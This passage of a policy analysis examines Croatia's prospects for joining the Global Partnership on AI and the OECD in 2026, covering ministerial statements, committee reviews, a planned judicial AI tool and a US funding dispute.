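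They may also have wanted a wider membership. GPAI's summary of the February meeting presents expansion as a way to bring in more national and regional perspectives, though "on the basis of shared values". A first Arab member clearly served that aim. Croatia has less to offer here, because 23 EU countries already belong to GPAI.

The decision suggests that Croatia, which is bound by EU law, would have little difficulty with the human rights condition. Adherence could be a bigger problem, since the two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, had both formally declared it before they joined. GPAI may therefore be strict about adherence, which is easy to check, and lenient about the human rights condition, which requires a judgement. Two admissions are too few to be sure, and any member, including these two, could take a stricter view of the next applicant.

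### The Croatian minister in New Delhi

Damir Habijan, the minister responsible for the application, was in New Delhi for the summit, which ran from 18 to 20 February. It is unknown whether he or another Croatian official attended the GPAI Council, as GPAI's summary does not list participants. The summary mentions "partners" as well as members, and applicants may be invited to GPAI meetings, so Croatia could have attended without being a member.

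The ministry's account, *Minister Habijan at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), does not mention GPAI. This means little, because the ministry wrote it during the summit, before the Council met on 20 February. The accompanying photo's file name gives the date as 18 February.

Habijan told journalists in New Delhi that the state was using AI to organise court judgments, to help people obtain land registry extracts through a virtual assistant, and on part of the e-Citizens portal, where people deal with the state online. Croatia had reported no public-sector AI projects in a 2024 OECD survey, so either these tools are newer than the survey or Croatia left them out. They would strengthen the part of an application that deals with responsible AI at home, provided that the ministry could explain how it checks them.

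The ministry was also planning a project called "Predictable Justice", which would summarise large cases for judges and other judicial officials. It would also help citizens decide whether going to court was worthwhile, based on the facts of their dispute and earlier case law. Habijan said this would save people time and money.

The second function could lead people to abandon good claims. If the system wrongly suggests that a tenant's claim to recover a deposit is weak, the tenant may drop the case, and no judge would see the mistake. Habijan said that people must not trust AI completely and that human intelligence must have the final say. That protects someone whose case reaches a judge better than someone who gives up beforehand. The tenant would need to know how often the system is wrong and where to get a second opinion, which is the kind of information the OECD Recommendation's transparency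 principle calls for.

Habijan stressed ethics and human oversight in New Delhi, whereas a year earlier in Paris the emphasis had been on not letting regulation hold back innovation. The New Delhi remarks are closer to GPAI's language, but they also fit the summit's theme, so they don't necessarily reflect a change of policy.

### OECD accession after January

Croatia's OECD accession also remained unfinished. The latest known count of completed reviews dates from 9 December 2025, when Prime Minister Andrej Plenković said that 20 of the 25 committees were satisfied. The number remaining may have fallen within days. The Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation said that Croatia had a successful discussion in the OECD's working party on bribery at about that time, and described the group's opinion as part of the final stage of accession.

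In late March Habijan spoke at an OECD anti-corruption forum in Paris. The ministry's report, *Minister Habijan attends OECD Global Anti-Corruption & Integrity Forum* (2026), describes Croatia as "approaching the final stages" of accession, though an earlier ministry notice had already placed it at the final stage. Such phrases are too loose to measure progress. Habijan also met Thailand's deputy prime minister, Borwornsak Uwanno, there to compare experiences of the process, which Thailand had begun two years after Croatia.

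The OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), from the annual ministerial meeting on 3 and 4 June, lists the accessions of Croatia and the seven other candidates as "ongoing". It names the candidates in alphabetical order and does not indicate which was furthest ahead. The outcomes published by the OECD (2026) include a new Recommendation on quantum technologies and a pilot version of the AI Policy Toolkit, but no decision on a new member, although the meeting would have been a natural occasion to announce an invitation.

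The management of state-owned companies remained an issue for Croatia. The OECD's economic survey of January 2026 had named it as a challenge, along with an ageing population, the green transition and the cost of housing, according to the Croatian Ministry of Finance. Parliament had passed two laws on state assets in July 2025, which the ministry considers consistent with OECD standards. A year later, speakers at a Zagreb conference were still discussing how to make such companies more efficient by aligning their rules with OECD recommendations and training their managers, as reported in HRT's *Državna poduzeća jačaju učinkovitost uz preporuke OECD-a* (2026). HRT does not suggest that this was delaying accession, but its report shows that changing how the companies work took longer than changing the law, and OECD committees examine both.

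In October the newspaper Glas Slavonije still expected Croatia to join soon. Jerković (2026), in *Ulazak u OECD zaokružit će hrvatske strateške interese*, presented joining the OECD as the last major step after the United Nations, NATO and the EU.

### "The technical part" in December

Tomislav Ćorić, who had succeeded Marko Primorac as finance minister, gave the most recent account at a conference in Zagreb in early December. He said Croatia had carried out the technical part of accession at the highest level and expected positive final assessments (Kušec 2026, *Ćorić*).

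It is unclear whose assessments Ćorić meant. Ćorić most likely meant that Croatia had done everything the committees asked for and that some of them had yet to give their formal opinions, but could also have meant the Council's overall judgement after all the opinions were in. Either way, the Council had almost certainly not yet invited Croatia, because a minister with an invitation to announce would not have spoken of waiting for assessments.

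The claim that the technical part was over also calls for some caution, because Croatian ministers have tended to describe the work as complete before it was. In December 2025 the economy minister, Ante Šušnjar, told HRT that Cormann was convinced Croatia would be a full member in 2026 because it had "fulfilled all the necessary prerequisites". On the same day, Plenković said that five committees remained. Ćorić is better informed than most, since the finance ministry was responsible for eight of the 25 committee reviews, but these probably did not include the one on digital policy.

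One of the bilateral issues concerns transatlantic trade practices, and it is not publicly known whether it has been settled. If not, it could delay the Council's decision even after every committee has given a favourable opinion.

Membership in 2026, which Plenković and other ministers had predicted, was practically impossible by December. Even with an immediate invitation, Croatia would have had less than four weeks to sign an accession agreement, ratify it and deposit the document in Paris. In theory, the political decision that Cormann had thought possible in 2026 could still come.

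Croatia was probably still outside GPAI in December. If so, Ćorić considered the technical part complete without GPAI membership. If that assessment was right, no committee can have required Croatia to join GPAI first, though one might still have asked it to apply.

Romania's case also suggests that GPAI membership was not required. Romania had 24 of its 25 favourable committee opinions by early April 2026 (Lupășteanu, 2026, *Senate's Abrudean says favourable opinion from Investment Committee marks milestone*), but was not on the GPAI list three months later. Unless the missing opinion was the one on digital policy, the digital policy committee had approved a candidate from outside GPAI. The committee could have accepted a promise to apply instead, so the case is weaker evidence against a request for an application.

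### The American argument about the OECD

In the autumn of 2026 a dispute in the United States over the OECD added some uncertainty. Ruhl (2026) writes in *Zašto bi OECD trebalo vratiti korijenima, a ne napustiti?* that some American officials wanted to reduce or end their country's funding of the organisation. Ruhl, a former delegate to the OECD, opposes leaving it but shares part of the criticism, arguing that since 2013 it has taken on too many subjects, such as environmental justice and gender-sensitive budgeting. Ruhl wants it to return to economic statistics and policy coordination, and to help its members compete with China over critical minerals, semiconductors and energy.

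It is unclear whether the dispute has affected enlargement. The United States could block Croatia's entry because the Council must decide unanimously, and a government that doubts the OECD's value may not want to enlarge it soon. A large cut in American funding could also leave the Secretariat with fewer staff for accession reviews, although this would affect Croatia less than Indonesia or Thailand, which began the accession process later.

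Ruhl's alternative could suit Croatia well. An OECD focused on economic cooperation among American allies would have good reason to admit a NATO member that had just signed the American-led statement on AI opportunities. Croatia's signature in September may have earned it goodwill in Washington, but there is no sign that the United States linked the statement to OECD accession.

A cut to the OECD's core budget would also affect GPAI, because that budget covers most of its costs. The eight GPAI members outside the OECD each contribute €20,000 a year, or €160,000 in total, and Croatia's dues would raise that to €180,000. This could not replace a substantial loss from the core budget. Croatia could then be joining a partnership with fewer staff and projects than the one its government considered in January.
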